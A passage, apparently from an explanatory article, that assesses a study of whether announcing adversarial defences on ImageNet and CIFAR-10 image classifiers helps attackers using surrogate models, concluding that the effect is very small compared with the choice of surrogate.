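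| Ordinary | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 34.8 | 36.4 |

If a defender announces that the model is defended, the attacker will use a defended surrogate, and the error rate will be 36.4%. The defender can instead keep quiet and secretly use an ordinary model 21.5% of the time. The attacker then does equally well with either surrogate and can't push the average error rate above 36.1%. Disclosure therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 points, calculated before rounding. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the increase was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

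The researchers take this as evidence that transparency can harm security. That is true in the game, but the effect is very small. The secret strategy also means running an undefended model a fifth of the time, which would be a bad choice if attackers ever got the parameters or found a well-matched surrogate. Announcing a defence is also different from publishing the defended model. Awad and colleagues warn that making one model more robust can leave others more exposed, because robust models make better surrogates, although they tested this only at 16/255. Even in the transparency study, disclosure mattered much less than the choice of surrogate, which changed the measured damage to defended CIFAR-10 models by 12.6 points.
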